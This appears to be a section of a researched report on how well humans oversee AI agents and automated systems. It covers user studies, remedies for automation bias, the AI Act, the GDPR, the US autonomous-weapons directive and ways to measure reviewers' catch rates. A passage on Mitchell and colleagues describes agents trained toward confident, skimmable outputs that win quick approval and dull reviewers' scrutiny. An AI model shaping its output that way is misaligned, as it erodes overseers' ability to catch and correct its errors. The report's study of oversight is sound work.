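| Average per session | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
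| Words per instruction to the agent | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Only the difference in instruction length was clearly larger than chance. PISTA itself flagged some of the problems counted, so not all of the small increase came from participants being more vigilant. Participants did explain more fully what the agent had done, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

Participants also trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues consider this a benefit because participants had seen how it reached its results. But one participant said this trust meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and the finished spreadsheets were barely more accurate. Taking part may therefore increase reviewers' confidence more than the share of errors they catch.

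Someone who takes part also has to stay with the agent while it works. In a preliminary study with eight people, very small steps disrupted the work, while large ones were hard to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite another experiment in which people and agents performed better together, but communication problems added steps when the researchers simulated the users. PISTA also relies on being able to restore an earlier version of the spreadsheet. An agent that sends emails or deletes files without a backup would have to pause before each of those actions.

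### Ranking the remedies

There is no strong evidence that any of these remedies helps people who approve an AI agent's commands. Forced thinking ranks first because researchers have tested it most widely, though the results conflict. Explaining automation bias ranks second, with a clear effect in a single experiment. Both produced smaller gains than the 31 percentage points Hossain and colleagues got from a better screen, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

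| Rank | Remedy | Evidence that people catch more errors | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced thinking, including judging first | A clear gain among 199 people, but no gain in a later study of 373 | No, only with AI advice on single decisions |
| 2 | Explaining automation bias | A third fewer wrong instructions followed in one student experiment | No |
| 3 | Practice with failures | A large effect on the first unannounced fault among 23 students, none on wrong advice | Partly, through feedback to programmers |
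| 4 | Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors among students, no significant effect on pilots | No |
| 5 | Planted tests with feedback | Laboratory searches for simple targets | Only to measure the catch rate |
| 6 | Taking part in the work | A small difference among 16 people that could be chance | Yes, with a spreadsheet agent |
| 7 | Separate reading by two people | A plausible argument, but no trial | No |
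| 8 | A second person without a set procedure, or a "Verify" prompt | No benefit in Skitka's experiment | No |

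## What laws require of the reviewer, and who is held responsible

Some companies have a person review a machine's decisions because a law requires it. The European Union has two such laws, and the US military has an internal directive on weapons. All three describe what the person must be able to do, but none specifies how many errors the person must catch.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan can qualify, while a coding agent that clears out a disk normally doesn't. The Act doesn't apply to weapons.

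The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
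- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Nothing on this list requires a system to wait for approval before acting. A system that acts immediately while a person monitors it and can stop it could comply if that level of oversight suits the risk, so Article 14 allows management by exception as well as management by consent.

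This law is one of the few that name a psychological bias, but it requires little of the provider. Overseers must be able to stay aware of a "possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness helps only partly. A regulator could argue that people who miss most of a system's errors can't "effectively" oversee it, but the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

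Article 14 requires approval before execution in one case, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows these people to work for the same organisation and to include the system's operator.

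A second check adds little if the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, so the rule's value depends largely on how organisations interpret "separately". The article doesn't require anyone to hide the first answer. It also allows EU or national law to drop the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, fields in which a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

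None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

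### When human involvement is only a formality

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

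The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer. If a bank employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal the software proposes, the bank can say that a human made the decision. Europe's data protection authorities rejected this argument in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

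The EU Court of Justice extended this reasoning in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA would describe its method only in outline, and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

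The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap, because the bank had a person involved in its decision, and the credit agency SCHUFA, the only one of the two that could explain the score, said it had decided nothing.

The judgment is based on what determines the outcome rather than on the formal decision. Applying it to an approval process takes more than checking how often reviewers agree with the machine, because agreement is ambiguous, as the approval rates for coding agents showed. Careful and careless reviewers can be told apart only by the cases in which the machine was wrong.

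### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must authorise every attack, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. People often think it does, including an army colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said so publicly in February 2021.

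The directive's provisions on autonomous weapons would make little sense if a person had to approve each engagement. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it puts most of them through the senior review described earlier, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive when the military need is urgent.

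The human judgment can therefore come earlier, when a commander decides to activate a weapon in a certain area, for a certain time and against certain kinds of target. That decision resembles a standing permission and has the same weakness as the preset firing parameters in Aegis.

According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may have six seconds to act, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. A rule strict enough for the strike would prevent the gun from firing in time. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the directive. Unless a document specifies which level is appropriate for which weapon, it is hard to show that a weapon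 falls short.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Confusion about this contributed to Patriot's destruction of the F/A-18 in 2003. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that its controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. A demonstration could include wrong targets and a count of how many the operators rejected, though the directive doesn't require this.

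### Changes in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House's June order to update the directive, says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition covers stopping or correcting a system but doesn't require approval in advance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

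In a response letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. A newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording.

Congress has also considered writing the phrase into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and would also require records of the data and logic behind the weapon's choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear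 weapon, but it otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons.

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

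Neither phrase clearly requires a person to approve each attack beforehand. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon is "involved" in what it does, and a person who can switch it off arguably has it "under control".

### Blame without control

If reviewers miss most errors, a law that requires a reviewer may mainly determine whom people blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) makes this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators bore much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it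 was closed because a control-room light showed that the system had sent the signal to close it.

Approval makes it particularly easy to shift blame onto the reviewer, because the log records a person's name beside every command. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they will approve about 86 of every 100. Most other reviewers would have approved those commands too, so punishing the person named in the log does little to prevent the next accident.

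Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight assigned to them. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because officials can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review both before the agency adopted the system.

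The argument that oversight legitimises bad systems is most convincing when an agency would have dropped the algorithm if it couldn't promise a human reviewer, and weaker when the same system would probably have been used without one. Coding agents seem closer to the second case, since many developers had turned off most approval requests before Anthropic made auto mode the default.

### Do agents weaken their own reviewers?

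Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse the more people use agents, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the skill and situational awareness they need to judge the agent's proposals.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves requests quickly, and the developer counts those approvals as evidence that the agent did well. Training then favours whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the user less critical, so the approvals become even less informative.

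This position paper presents the loop as a risk and includes no experiment that follows it from start to finish. Of the loop's parts, falling attention is well documented, but the evidence for lost skill is weaker. The colonoscopy study, for example, had no comparison group.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, which gives this reply some support. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because they still depend on the attention and skill that using agents wears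 down.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to take on much of the work that now falls to users. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the task without AI. They also recommend that reviewers should not benefit when the AI's output is approved. Ordinary use of a coding agent conflicts with this recommendation, since the developer who reviews the deletion of "old_exports" also needs the disk space.

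### The case for a named reviewer

Without a reviewer, blame for an accident would still be disputed, because the software company could point to the customer's settings and the customer could point to the software. A named reviewer with the power to refuse gives investigators a person to question first and the injured party someone who has to answer for the decision.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on Ramos's own experience to defend human judgment. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

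Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by flagging contradictions in the reports. But he argues that a machine should not make such decisions in close ground combat, because soldiers there have to infer what people intend and software can only compare patterns. The story is good evidence that a named decision-maker keeps responsibility clear, but poor evidence that human judgment prevents errors, since a trained officer with several sources of information still got it wrong.

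Responsibility can be traced only if the machine did what the person approved. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if the drones hunt for individual tanks and break the laws of war.

Investigators needn't stop at identifying who approved an action. The Ministry of Defence's investigation of the Tornado loss, for example, looked well beyond the Patriot crew's decision to fire. Investigators could do the same for an AI agent if the log recorded what the screen showed, how long the reviewer had to decide, and which evidence was missing. They could then judge whether a competent person in that position could have caught the error.

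### What an inspector could test

An inspector could check whether a reviewer is present, whether that person can refuse, and how many wrong commands they catch. The rules cover these unevenly:

| Rule | Presence of a person | Power to refuse or stop | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | During use, with two people for some biometric matches | Required, as appropriate | No figure, only awareness of automation bias |
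| GDPR, Article 22 | Needed if the decision is not to count as solely automated | Authority and competence to change the decision | No figure |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators, but not at every engagement | Varies with the weapon | No figure, but a demonstration before fielding for some weapons |
| Senate committee draft (2026) | Supervision by operators | Ability to intervene or end an attack | No figure, but a database of failures |

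The reviewer's presence is the easiest requirement to check, because an inspector needs only a staff rota and a log of approvals, but it is also the easiest to fake. To test the power to refuse, the inspector could have a reviewer reject a harmless command and see whether the machine stops. The inspector should also ask what happens to employees who refuse often, because reviewers have little real power to refuse if each refusal counts against a productivity target.

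To measure the catch rate, a company has to plant errors, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. A company that planted 1,000 wrong commands across its staff would know its overall catch rate to within about three percentage points. Suppose one company's reviewers catch 14% of planted errors and another's catch 60%. If both companies have trained reviewers with a working "refuse" button, an inspector who checked only that reviewers were present and had the power to refuse would rate the companies equally.

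A legal minimum catch rate would be hard to set. A company could plant easy errors, or reach any target by refusing nearly everything, so the law would also have to control the choice of errors and limit false refusals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge individual staff. The right minimum also depends on how much harm a wrong command could do. A regulator could start by requiring companies to report their catch rate and false refusal rate, with a sample of the planted commands.
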